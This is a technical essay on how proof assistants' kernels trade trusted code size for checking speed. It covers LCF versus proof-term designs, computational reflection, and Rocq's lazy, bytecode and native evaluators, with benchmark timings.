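# Trading kernel size for checking speed in very large proofs

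## What a proof checker does and what has to be trusted

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer checks step by step. The best known include Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light and HOL4. Mathematicians use them on theorems whose proofs are too long or intricate to referee with confidence, and engineers use them to prove that hardware designs and programs meet their specifications. One component, the kernel, ultimately accepts or rejects every proof. Designers try to keep it small because a mistake in the kernel can let a false theorem through, while a mistake elsewhere in the system normally cannot. Small kernels tend to be slow, which hardly matters for most mathematics, but some proofs contain calculations so large that a minimal kernel would take years to check them. Designers therefore add code to speed up the kernel,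 and anyone who relies on the proofs has to trust that code too.

A proof checker checks formal proofs. *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) describes a formal proof as one in which every inference goes back to the axioms, with no routine step left out and no appeal to intuition. Ordinary papers omit routine steps, and writing everything out can make a text far longer. Hales cites a calculation that the number "1" takes more than 4 trillion symbols when written in the primitive symbols of Bourbaki's *Theory of Sets*. Proof assistants limit this growth by naming definitions and reusing theorems. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

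A user writes a script of short commands, called tactics, such as "argue by induction on n" or "simplify both sides". Each tactic is a program that works out the elementary steps and submits them to the kernel, so nobody types those steps by hand. Even if a tactic is clumsy or wrong, or was written by an AI system, the worst outcome should be a rejected proof. Gonthier relied on this in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* when he wrote his own command language on top of Coq. His extensions could only prepare candidate proofs, so they could not affect whether the result was sound.

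### The de Bruijn criterion and the trusted base

In 1968 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, the first program to check general mathematical proofs, and a standard for judging later proof assistants is named after him. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, gives the usual wording, quoted in Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022): a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program". The proof may be huge, but the program that confirms that each step follows one of the permitted rules must be small enough for a sceptic to read, or to write their own instead.

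A checker's size matters because reading the checker has to be less work than reading the proofs. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* reports J Moore's remark that, until Shankar used the early prover NQTHM for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs. By contrast, HOL Light's logic has ten rules of inference and three axioms, plus a mechanism for defining new constants and types, and Hales fits the whole system on one printed page.

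The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted theorem to be true: the kernel, the compiler that built it, the runtime and libraries it calls, the hardware and the axioms. Gonthier lists the processor, the operating system, the Coq checker and the OCaml compiler. He defends relying on them because none is specific to his theorem and other people use them all daily for unrelated work. This defence is fair for widely used parts but weaker for code that few proofs use. Even when a kernel has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, other parts must still be trusted. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says of one such kernel that there could still be bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime, including the library for large whole numbers.

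### Two ways to build a kernel

One of the two standard designs arose from a shortage of memory. In 1972 Robin Milner built a proof checker called LCF at Stanford, which kept each proof as a data structure. The machine could address little more than a megabyte, and proofs soon filled it. For the successor system at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. Gordon, who helped finish that system, compares this in *From LCF to HOL* to a lecturer at a small blackboard rubbing out the early parts of a proof to make room for later ones.

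Discarding proofs is safe only if nobody can fake a theorem. To prevent this, Milner designed ML, a programming language with a protected data type for theorems. The type's only initial values are the axioms, and only the inference rules can produce new ones. For example, a tactic that has the theorems "A implies B" and "A" can pass them to the function for modus ponens, which checks that they fit together and returns the theorem "B". If they do not fit, the call fails. ML's type checker prevents any other code from creating a theorem value, so every theorem value must have been derived from the axioms by the inference rules. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle all use this design, known as the LCF architecture.

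Rocq and Lean keep the proof. Their logics treat a statement as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has that type. A tactic builds the expression, called a proof term, and the kernel checks it. Users can then save the term to a file for other programs to check. Lean now ships with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command checks a development with all of them.

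People still disagree about which design deserves more trust, and a 2026 incident provided a test case. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The proof was worthless because it exploited a bug, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the incident as a sign that stored proofs are a useless burden, since he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) gives details that weaken this conclusion. Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain data types. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug, which its maintainers had fixed a week before anyone reported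 the Lean bug. Kumar's proof had passed a week-old version of nanoda. The second checker therefore made it harder to get a false proof accepted, but not impossible.

Paulson's other argument is harder to answer. The Lean bug lay in the kernel's support for inductive types, which are data types defined in terms of themselves, such as lists and trees. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel contains the rules for these types. The HOL systems derive them from a handful of axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson has worked on the LCF family since the 1980s and de Moura created Lean, so neither is neutral, but the engineering favours Paulson on this point because less code in the kernel means fewer places for a fatal error. The drawback, as Paulson conceded in 2022, is that a sceptic must trust an LCF kernel, because the system produces no certificate for anyone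 else to check.

### Equality by computation

Rocq and Lean also differ from the HOL family in a way that matters a great deal for long calculations. Gonthier illustrates the difference with two statements, P(2 + 2) and P(4), where P is any property of numbers. In Coq's logic these are the same statement, so a proof of one is also a proof of the other. If P(x) is "4 = x", then the trivial proof that 4 = 4 also proves that 4 = 2 + 2.

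To see what the kernel does with this, take the textbook definition of whole numbers, in which every number is either 0 or the successor S of another number. So 2 is S(S(0)). Two equations define addition:

- 0 + m = m
- S(n) + m = S(n + m)

Given 2 + 2, the kernel applies the second equation twice and the first once to get S(S(S(S(0)))), which is 4. It compares this with the other side and finds the same expression. None of the three steps goes into the stored proof. Testing whether two expressions are equal by computation alone is called conversion.

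Proof terms in Rocq and Lean are therefore less complete than they look. According to the Mathematics and Computation blog post *What is a formal proof?*, the terms that Coq stores lack large subtrees of equality reasoning, and the file amounts to instructions from which the checker rebuilds the full proof as it runs. When Lean's "decide" tactic is asked to prove 2 + 2 = 4, it produces a term of about two nodes, which the kernel checks by evaluating a small program to "true". *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* contrasts this with the simplifier, which writes out long, explicit chains of rewriting steps. A short proof term may therefore take longer to check than a long one. In the Four Color proof, Gonthier used two logical steps in place of a longhand argument with over 20 million cases, and Coq took an hour to check those two steps.

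### Size, time and trusted code

Designers of proof checkers trade off the size of the stored proof, the time it takes to check, and the amount of code that has to be trusted. An LCF kernel stores no proof, so anyone who wants to repeat the check must rerun the script, including any searching its tactics do. Conversion makes the stored proof tiny but doesn't change the running time, and it requires the kernel to contain an evaluator, the part of a checker that runs programs written in the logic. A better evaluator cuts the time but usually adds code. Recording every step of a calculation and giving the record to a very simple checker keeps the trusted code small, but the record can take up a huge amount of storage.

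Barendregt and Wiedijk mention 13,338 × 3,145,727 = 41,957,706,726 as the kind of calculation that people do on paper or by machine. Written with only 0 and S, the answer is a chain of almost 42 billion S's, which takes up about 42 gigabytes at one byte per symbol. A kernel that handled a million symbols a second would need more than eleven and a half hours just to write it down.

Binary notation helps enormously, because the same answer has only 36 binary digits. Long multiplication of a 14-digit by a 22-digit binary number takes 308 single-digit products, plus the additions. Suppose a minimal kernel needs 1,000 elementary inferences for the whole job and performs a million inferences a second. One multiplication then takes a millisecond, which is too short to notice. These are round figures for illustration, and a real system might be ten times better or worse.

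| Multiplications | Elementary inferences | Time at a million inferences a second | Storage at 100 bytes an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 thousand | 1 millisecond | 100 kilobytes |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 17 minutes | 100 gigabytes |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 12 days | 100 terabytes |
| 1 trillion | 1 quadrillion | 32 years | 100 petabytes |

An ordinary processor core doing a billion multiplications a second would finish the last row in about 17 minutes. On these assumptions, justifying every step from first principles takes a million times as long. A billion steps are awkward to store but take a tolerable time to run. A trillion steps are more than most people can store, and a thousand trillion would also take too long to run.

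Ordinary mathematics stays far from these figures. De Moura reports that con-leche, a new Lean kernel that Lean's community later used on the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But length alone can cause trouble. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that compiling the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic produced for Fermat's Last Theorem exhausted the available memory, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling runs all the tactics as well as the kernel, so this is little evidence of the kernel's share of the load.

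### The statement that no kernel checks

A kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but no kernel, however small or fast, can check that the statement means what its readers think it means. Xena gives an example in which someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be noticed because no proof could succeed. If a mistake instead made the statement too easy, the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

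How much a careful reader must read varies widely. For the Four Color Theorem, Gonthier puts it at about 30 lines of topology and 200 lines defining the real numbers, out of some 60,000. The company Axiom recently proved a statement of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and that statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, and Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them.

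Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code. Xena found that for around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof written in English. That is a serious objection to treating the Lean file as a referee's report on the paper, but it does not cast doubt on the formal theorem, which has its own proof.

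Lean's developers offer a partial remedy, a tool called comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI output. A trusted person writes a file containing the theorem statement and no proof. The tool then confirms that the submitted proof has exactly that statement, including every definition it depends on, and uses only the permitted axioms. This stops a prover from substituting a different theorem. It cannot detect a mistake in the trusted person's statement, and the manual lists human error in that file among the remaining risks.

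Pure mathematics is the easy case because its definitions are mostly settled before anyone formalizes them. When a theorem is about a physical device or software, someone has to decide which formula stands for "safe" or "correct", and no formula matches the world exactly. Paulson criticizes computer security research, where he says researchers have often modelled a protocol in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted, either a proof of correctness or an attack that does not exist.

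## Computational reflection: replacing proof steps with a program

Computational reflection uses conversion to prove claims much larger than 2 + 2 = 4. The user writes a program inside the logic to decide some question, then proves once that its answers are right. From then on, the kernel runs the program instead of checking a long chain of proof steps. Gonthier used this method for the case analysis in the Four Color Theorem.

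Melquiond (2026), in *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*, breaks the method into four steps. To prove a statement Q:

1. Define a type of data, a program f that takes an item of this data and returns true or false, and a property P that such items may have.
2. Prove, once and for all, that for every x, if f(x) = true then P(x).
3. Find a particular item y for which P(y) is the same statement as Q, up to conversion.
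4. Offer the trivial proof of "true = true" as a proof that f(y) = true.

In the last step, the user offers a proof of "true = true" as the proof of "f(y) = true". The proof is one word long, because everything equals itself. The kernel has to check whether the two statements are the same, so it runs f on y. If the result is true, the statements match, and the theorem from step 2 gives P(y), which is Q. If the result is false, the kernel rejects the proof, because "false = true" does not match "true = true".

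### Proving that 2048 is even

A small example shows what this saves. Suppose a Coq library defines the even numbers by two rules:

- 0 is even.
- If n is even, then n + 2 is even.

The longhand proof that 2048 is even uses the first rule once and the second rule 1,024 times. A one-line tactic can write it, but the stored proof is larger than it looks because each use of the second rule records the n it applies to, and Coq's basic whole numbers are chains of S's. The recorded values 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2046 contain 1,047,552 S's in total. Coq hides these values when it prints the proof, so the length seems to grow in proportion to the number when it actually grows faster. The textbook chapter *Library Cpdt.Reflection* has an example of this for the number 256. Coq can reduce the problem by keeping a single copy of repeated parts in memory.

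The reflective proof starts with a program:

- is_even(0) = true
- is_even(1) = false
- is_even(n + 2) = is_even(n)

The next step is to prove that if is_even(n) = true, then n is even. The proof follows the program case by case. For 0, the first rule shows that 0 is even. For 1, the assumption becomes "false = true", which is impossible, so there is nothing to prove. For n + 2, the assumption reduces to is_even(n) = true, so n is even by induction, and the second rule shows that n + 2 is even.

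The proof for 2048 is now this theorem, applied to 2048 and to the trivial proof of "true = true". These are the timings on one machine:

| | Longhand proof | Reflective proof |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 2.92 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Time to check | 2.71 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| S's in the proof, written out in full | about 1 million | a few thousand |

For 4096, the longhand proof took 11.98 seconds to build and 16.01 seconds to check. Doubling the number from 2048 multiplied the building time by about four and the checking time by about six, which fits a proof whose written-out size grows with the square of the number.

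The kernel still has to do the computation. Evaluating is_even(2048) takes 1,024 rounds of subtracting 2, one for each use of the second rule in the longhand proof. Each round is much faster, because the kernel no longer has to read a recorded proof step and check that it fits the next one. But the kernel still has to run every round, even if a program needs a trillion of them. The dissertation *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software*, which surveys Coq's performance problems, notes that total proof size is sometimes, surprisingly, not the bottleneck.

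The longhand proof is still recoverable, because the proof of the general theorem is a program, and running it on 2048 produces the chain of 1,025 rule applications. Coq's kernel treats the short and long proofs as equal.

The method needs concrete values to compute with. If n is unknown, the program reduces is_even(n + 2) to is_even(n) and cannot reduce it further, so the user has to prove "if n is even, then n + 2 is even" in the ordinary way.

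### Reification: turning a goal into data

In the evenness example the input was a number, which is already data. Most goals are formulas or equations, and a program inside the logic cannot inspect how those are written. Chaieb and Nipkow explain in *Verifying and reflecting quantifier elimination for Presburger arithmetic* that this is because two expressions can look different and still be equal. A function that counted the plus signs in an expression would return 1 for x + 0 and 0 for x. But x + 0 equals x, and a function must give equal results for equal inputs, so the logic would prove 1 = 0.

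The solution is to represent the expression as a syntax tree, a value of a data type that a program inside the logic can take apart. A second function, the interpretation, turns a tree back into the expression it describes. Reification does the reverse, turning an expression into its tree. No function inside the logic can do this, so a tactic does it from outside.

*Library Cpdt.Reflection* works through an example with an operation + about which we know only that it is associative and has an identity element e. The goal is

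((a + b) + c) + d = (a + (b + c)) + d

The tactic reifies each side as a tree. A program then flattens each tree into a list of its leaves, and the two lists are identical. A theorem proved beforehand establishes that flattening a tree does not change the value of the expression. Both sides therefore equal a + (b + (c + (d + e))), and the trivial proof that this equals itself finishes the argument. The stored proof contains the two trees, the name of the theorem and that trivial proof, but none of the steps that moved a bracket. In this common variation, the program returns a simplified expression instead of true or false.

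The tactic that reifies the goal does not have to be trusted. If it builds the wrong tree, the interpretation of that tree will not match the goal, and the kernel will reject the proof.

### Why this does not strengthen the logic

Logicians use "reflection" for something more powerful, and Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, distinguishes the two meanings. In 1931 Gödel showed that a formal system with basic arithmetic can encode its own statements and proofs as numbers, so it can express the claim "φ is provable" for any of its statements φ. A logical reflection principle adds axioms of the form "if φ is provable, then φ".

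The system cannot prove all of these axioms itself. If φ is "0 = 1", the axiom is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that. Löb showed in 1955 that the system can prove the axiom for a given φ only if it can already prove φ. Adding the axioms therefore gives a stronger system, which has a stronger reflection principle of its own, so the process can be repeated. Feferman, who coined the term "reflection principle", showed in 1962 that repeating the process transfinitely with one version of the principle is enough to prove every true sentence of number theory.

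Adding a consistent system's own consistency statement as an axiom can make the system inconsistent. Suppose S is consistent, and T is S plus the false axiom "S is inconsistent". T is still consistent, because S cannot disprove that axiom. But adding "T is consistent" to T produces a contradiction. T contains every axiom of S, so if T is consistent, S is too, which contradicts the axiom "S is inconsistent".

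Computational reflection carries no such risk, because it proves only what the logic could already prove. In Rocq, the theorem about the program f is an ordinary theorem, proved with the existing rules. The theorem also covers only a limited class of statements, such as equations between polynomials. Some limit is unavoidable, because an interpretation function for the whole logic would define truth for all of the logic's own statements, and Tarski showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

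### From Boutin's tactic to the Poincaré principle

Programs that extend a prover are older than Coq. Harrison describes FOL, Weyhrauch's system from around 1980, which let users attach any program to a function symbol, even one that turned 1 + 1 into 1. Boyer and Moore prevented this in their prover NQTHM in 1981. Before adding a simplifier, a user had to prove in NQTHM that it never changed the value of an expression. Their example simplifier cancelled matching terms in equations, and one of them took a day to prove it correct.

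In Coq, the motivation for reflection was the size of stored proofs. The Rocq manual describes the history of "ring", a tactic that proves equations between polynomials. Samuel Boutin first wrote ACDSimpl, which rearranged both sides of an equation by rewriting them one small step at a time. Each step copied the whole surrounding expression into the proof, so a few hundred steps produced proofs too big for Coq's checker. Boutin then rebuilt the tactic using reflection and described the approach in *Using reflection to build efficient and certified decision procedures* (1997).

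The current version of ring reifies each side of an equation as a polynomial and runs a verified program that puts it into a standard form. For example, x(3 + yx + 25(1 − z)) + zx becomes 28x − 24xz + xxy. If ring can't interpret a subexpression, such as f(5), it assigns it a number and treats it as a variable. The size of the proof is proportional to the number of additions and multiplications in the original expression. According to the manual, checking these proofs still takes some time because the kernel has a lot to compute, but it needs much less memory.

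The manual also describes cases where reflection is a bad choice. Some tactics search through many possibilities, backtrack, and produce a short proof. Rewriting such a tactic as a program in the logic would make the search slower and save hardly any space.

Computational reflection relies on what Henk Barendregt named the Poincaré principle. As Barendregt and Wiedijk state it, equations of a certain class need no proof, provided that an algorithm can check them. The name comes from Henri Poincaré's remark in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that working out 2 + 2 = 4 is a verification and not a real proof. Barendregt and Barendsen cite the book in *Autarkic Computations in Formal Proofs* (2002).

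A logic without types like Rocq's can also adopt the principle. In *Computational set theory*, Wiedijk (2014) imagines adding it to ordinary set theory as a single extra rule, which would let users take the results of programs in a small language without proof. Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that the principle makes the de Bruijn criterion somewhat harder to meet, because the checker must now contain an evaluator. They argue in its defence that the basic steps of a computation are simple. That is true of a basic evaluator, but less so of the fast ones that large proofs need.

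### Harrison's objection

In 1995 many researchers believed that LCF-style provers such as HOL were doomed to be too slow, because every procedure had to end in elementary inferences. Reflection was the usual remedy on offer. Harrison, who went on to write HOL Light, looked for evidence behind this belief and found almost none. Harrison gave several reasons to doubt it:

- The slowest part of most HOL proofs was the user's own thinking, so a faster kernel would hardly change how much people got done.
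- Much of the work of a proof procedure is search, and the search can take place outside the kernel. Only the successful path has to become inferences.
- A prover can often apply a general theorem, proved once, and so avoid repeating its proof for every case. This gives some of the benefit of reflection with no new machinery.

Harrison also tried a deliberately difficult case, binary decision diagrams, which are a way of testing logical formulas that relies on sharing data in memory. A version that went through HOL's inference rules was about 40 times slower than a direct one. Harrison considered this slowdown significant but not outrageous, and argued that a constant factor like this seldom determines whether a problem can be solved.

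Harrison's one large concession in the survey was that deriving sums by inference could be enormously slower than using the processor's own arithmetic. How much this mattered would depend on how often people needed proofs about large numbers. They didn't need them often in 1995, but some of the largest proofs since then, including that of the Kepler conjecture, have contained huge amounts of arithmetic.

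Reflection also had a drawback that its supporters tended to pass over. If the prover runs the verified program by inference, it gains little or no speed. To be fast, the program has to run as real code, and then someone must show that the code does the same thing as the function in the logic. Every system that Harrison surveyed ran such code without a complete proof that the two matched. By Harrison's count, only one major practical prover, NQTHM, had used reflection at all, and its users seldom did.

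Later work in HOL-style provers supports part of this argument. Optimized code for Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 uses the provers' ordinary inference rules to replay proofs found by Z3, an automatic solver. It was often orders of magnitude faster than earlier code for the same job, and it could sometimes replay a proof in less time than Z3 had taken to find it. Harrison had predicted both that careful programming would remove much of the inefficiency and that search would often take longer than inference.

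The best evidence on the other side also comes from an LCF-style prover. In 2005 Chaieb and Nipkow used Isabelle/HOL to verify a decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers that use addition and comparison but never multiply two variables together. The reflective version ran up to 200 times as fast as a comparable tactic. Chaieb and Nipkow accepted Harrison's point that the speedup was only a constant factor, but replied that a factor of 200 "is worth it".

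Chaieb and Nipkow later made a more careful comparison in *Proof Synthesis and Reflection for Linear Arithmetic*. They programmed two algorithms, one for whole numbers and one for real numbers, each once by proof synthesis and once by reflection, and ran them on formulas from the literature and from Isabelle developments.

| | Formulas | By inference | By reflection | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
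| Whole numbers | 99 | 463 seconds | 3.48 seconds | 133 times |
| Real numbers | 45 | 378 seconds | 5.96 seconds | 63 times |

They had deliberately not optimized either version, so better tactics might have narrowed the gap, but the lack of optimization alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 100.

Whether these results refute Harrison depends on the size of the job. The whole-number formulas took an average of 4.7 seconds each by inference. That is annoying for someone working interactively, but it doesn't stop them from finishing a proof, so Harrison was right about everyday use. For a long calculation, the same 133-fold speedup can decide whether anyone attempts it, because it cuts a year of computing to less than three days.

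The gain had the drawback that Harrison had described. Isabelle translated the verified procedure into ML code, ran the code outside the kernel and accepted the result as a theorem. Chaieb and Nipkow say that this is sound only if the code generator is correct. Evaluating the procedure by rewriting inside the prover would have avoided that assumption, but they considered this usually far too slow. Coq's users did not need a new rule for reflection, because the kernel already contained an evaluator, but their gain depended on how fast that evaluator ran programs.

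## How proof checkers run programs: rewriting, bytecode and native code

The slowest way for a proof assistant to run a program is to turn every step of the calculation into logical inferences, which adds almost nothing to the trusted base. The fastest is to use an ordinary compiler, but then anyone who relies on the result has to trust that compiler too.

### Rewriting by inference

HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL use higher-order logic, which has no rule for computation. These systems evaluate an expression by rewriting it. A program outside the kernel replaces one part at a time, using equations already proved, and justifies each replacement with the kernel's ordinary inference rules.

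Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, illustrate the cost with a function that adds up a list. It returns 0 for an empty list, and otherwise adds the first number to the sum of the rest. Given the expression sum [5, 9, 1], the rewriter returns the theorem sum [5, 9, 1] = 15. At each step it has to:

- find the part of the expression to evaluate next
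- compare that part with the left-hand side of each equation it has been given
- fill in the variables of the equation that fits
- rebuild the rest of the expression around the new part.

The numbers are expressions too. If Bit0(n) stands for 2n and Bit1(n) for 2n + 1, then 5 is Bit1(Bit0(Bit1(0))). To add 5 and 9, the rewriter works through their binary digits with rules such as Bit1(m) + Bit0(n) = Bit1(m + n) and others for carrying.

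As with any tactic, a mistake in the rewriter can only make a proof fail. Even so, Bruno Barras changed one of these kernels, HOL4's, to suit Eval, a faster rewriter he wrote in 2000. The changed kernel represented variables as numbers instead of names and could postpone substitutions until it needed them. HOL Light has a version of Eval without those kernel changes.

*Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (Abrahamsson and Myreen, 2023) reports timings for all three systems on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to the state of its neighbours. For a hundred steps on a 100-by-100 grid, or a million cell updates, HOL4 took 54 seconds, Isabelle 148 seconds and HOL Light 1,474 seconds. Ordinary compiled code would finish in a fraction of a second.

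### Lazy conversion in Rocq

Rocq's kernel has its own evaluator for conversion, the kernel's test of equality by computation. By default, the evaluator works lazily, computing only as much as the test needs for a yes or no answer.

Melquiond gives an example where lazy conversion is essential. The expressions 15! and 15 × 14! are equal by computation, but 15! is more than 1.3 trillion, and no computer could reasonably write it out as a chain of S's. Lazy conversion only needs to unfold the definition of factorial once on the left, which gives 15 × 14! on both sides.

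The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Simplify each side until its outermost operation is clear, without unfolding any named definition.
2. If the same operation is outermost on both sides, compare its arguments, starting from the right. If they all match, the two sides are equal.
3. If they do not all match, unfold a named definition on one side and return to step 1. If both sides have a definition to unfold, a component called the oracle chooses between them.

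The kernel answers no when neither side can be simplified any further and the two still differ.

The order of unfolding cannot change the answer, so a bad choice by the oracle costs only time. It can cost a great deal, though. EPFL's *A certificate-based conversion checking algorithm for Rocq?* shows this with a function designed to be slow. Let boom(0) = 0, and let boom(n) = boom(n − 1) + boom(n − 1), with 1 added when n is 24. Each call makes two more, so computing boom(25) takes about 67 million calls. Let apply(f, x) mean f(x), and consider the goal

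apply(h, boom(26)) = apply(g, boom(25))

where h is a function that ignores its input and always returns apply(g, boom(25)). Unfolding "apply" once on the left makes the two sides identical. But "apply" is outermost on both sides, so at step 2 the kernel compares boom(26) with boom(25). These are different numbers, 4 and 2, and the kernel has to compute boom(25) in full to find that out. It then discards the work and tries something else. Raising both inputs by 1 doubles the time, so a goal that needs one step can keep the kernel busy for years.

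Rocq users run into a milder form of this problem when they type "Qed", the command that sends a finished proof to the kernel. A tactic may have simplified the goal quickly, but the stored proof does not record the steps it took, so the kernel has to search for them again. Users can influence the search by setting which definitions the oracle unfolds early or late. EPFL suggests storing the steps so that the kernel could replay them. The heuristics could then move out of the kernel, making it smaller and more predictable.

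Lazy conversion is also slow when there is no shortcut and the kernel has to compute. In 2002, on a 1 GHz Pentium III, Coq's lazy evaluator took 466 seconds to compute 9! with numbers written as chains of S's. The bytecode interpreter of OCaml, the language Coq is written in, did the same calculation in 0.35 seconds.

### The bytecode machine

Those timings come from *A Compiled Implementation of Strong Reduction* (2002), in which Grégoire and Leroy set out to close the gap. Coq's old evaluator walked over an expression stored as a tree and determined the next step at every node. Grégoire and Leroy instead translated the expression into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for a virtual machine, and ran that. They used a slightly modified version of OCaml's virtual machine.

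It needed modifying because a proof checker's kernel may have to run the body of a function that has received no input, which ordinary programming languages such as OCaml do not do. For example, the kernel might need to decide whether the function that takes x to 0 + x is the same as the function that takes x to x, without a value for x.

Grégoire and Leroy therefore added a new kind of value, the accumulator, to stand for an unknown. When the machine applies an accumulator to an argument, the result is another accumulator with the argument stored inside. A separate procedure, called readback, uses accumulators to look inside functions. Melquiond shows how this works on a pair made up of 1 + 1 and the function that takes x to 0 + x:

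1. The machine evaluates the pair. It turns 1 + 1 into 2 and leaves the function alone.
2. Readback applies the function to a new unknown, y, and the machine evaluates 0 + y to y.
3. Readback rebuilds the function as "take y to y" and returns the pair of 2 and this function.

An accumulator has the same memory layout as a compiled function, so the machine can apply either one without first testing which it is. Programs that contain no unknowns therefore run at full speed.

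The main test was part of Gonthier and Werner's Coq proof of the Four Color Theorem, which runs a colouring program on many planar graphs, grouped by perimeter. For comparison, Grégoire and Leroy exported the program from Coq and compiled it to machine code with OCaml's ordinary compiler.

| Perimeter | Lazy conversion | Bytecode machine | Exported program, native code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 56.7 seconds | 1.68 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
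| 12 | 259 seconds | 6.50 seconds | 1.92 seconds |
| 13 | 680 seconds | 14.8 seconds | 4.11 seconds |
| 14 | out of memory | 69.6 seconds | 19.8 seconds |

The bytecode machine was between 33 and 45 times as fast as lazy conversion, and it completed the largest group, which the old evaluator could not finish. On Coq's standard library, where proofs involve little computation, it was 3% slower because producing bytecode took time.

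The trusted base grew to include a bytecode compiler and a readback procedure, both written in OCaml, and a virtual machine written in C. Grégoire proved the design correct in 5,000 lines of Coq, but the proof covers a mathematical description of the machine, and Abrahamsson and colleagues describe the implementation that Coq runs as completely unverified. The proof is good evidence against a flaw in the method, but it does not rule out a programming error in the C code.

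Rocq still has both engines. The vm_compute tactic selects the bytecode machine and marks the stored proof so that the kernel uses the same engine. The bytecode machine evaluates arguments fully before using them. This suits a long calculation that ends in "true", but it would be hopeless for checking 15! = 15 × 14! with numbers written as chains of S's.

### Native compilation

In the 2002 tests, the exported program ran 3.5 to 5.6 times as fast in native code as in Coq's bytecode machine. In *Full reduction at full throttle* (2011), Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire got most of that speedup without writing a compiler. Their method, which Rocq users now call native_compute, translates the expression into an OCaml program, compiles it to machine code with the standard OCaml compiler, runs the code and reads back the result.

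Most of the translation is direct. Coq's addition has one case for 0 and one for S(n). The OCaml version has the same two, plus a third for when the first number is an accumulator. The program cannot continue in that case, so it returns a larger accumulator that records the unfinished addition.

The hard part was representing accumulators, which OCaml doesn't have. Boespflug and colleagues wrote them as OCaml functions that accept any number of arguments and store each one. The program also changes a tag in the function's memory block so that readback can tell an accumulator from an ordinary function. OCaml's type checker would normally forbid this, so the translation uses unsafe operations to bypass it. They consider this acceptable because Coq has already checked the types of the original expression.

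They compared the three engines on a 64-bit machine:

| Test | Lazy conversion | Bytecode machine | Native code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Color Theorem, main computation | not tested | 3 hours 7 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Testing whether a Mersenne number is prime | 10 minutes 10 seconds | 29.8 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Cooper's procedure for whole-number arithmetic | not tested | 48.2 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
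| Binary decision diagrams | 4 minutes 53 seconds | 22.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| 134 million trivial function calls | 2 minutes 27 seconds | 14.3 seconds | 1.05 seconds |

Native code was two to five times as fast as bytecode on most of the realistic tests. The gain was largest for the trivial calls, which allocate no memory, and smaller for programs that spend much of their time managing memory. The gain on the Four Color computation fell from about fivefold to threefold on a 32-bit machine, where the bytecode interpreter had an extra optimization.

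This approach can probably be made only a little faster. When Boespflug and colleagues exported the trivial-call test from Coq as a plain OCaml program, it took 76% as long as the version with accumulators. Native compilation also delays the start of the calculation, because the compiler has to run first. Rocq reduces this delay by compiling definitions in advance and storing the machine code, but the bytecode machine can still be the better choice for a short calculation.

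Using native_compute adds the whole OCaml compiler to the trusted base. Boespflug and colleagues point out that the compiler was already trusted, because it compiles Coq itself. This defence is reasonable but understates the change, because the compiler translates Coq's own source code once per release and every user then tests the result. With native_compute, it translates a new program for each large proof, and one of these programs might trigger a rare compiler fault that Coq's source never triggers.

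### A fast evaluator for the HOL family

HOL provers had no fast evaluator in the kernel, and adding one would normally undermine the argument that their kernels are small. Abrahamsson and Myreen addressed this by adding an evaluator to the kernel of Candle, a version of HOL Light whose kernel has a machine-checked proof of soundness. They then extended the proof to cover the evaluator.

A user gives Candle's compute function an expression and a list of theorems that define the functions in it. The kernel then:

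1. converts the expression into a compact internal form, in which numbers are the host language's own integers and each function is a position in a table
2. runs an interpreter on it
3. converts the result back into an expression of the logic
4. returns the theorem that the original expression equals the result.

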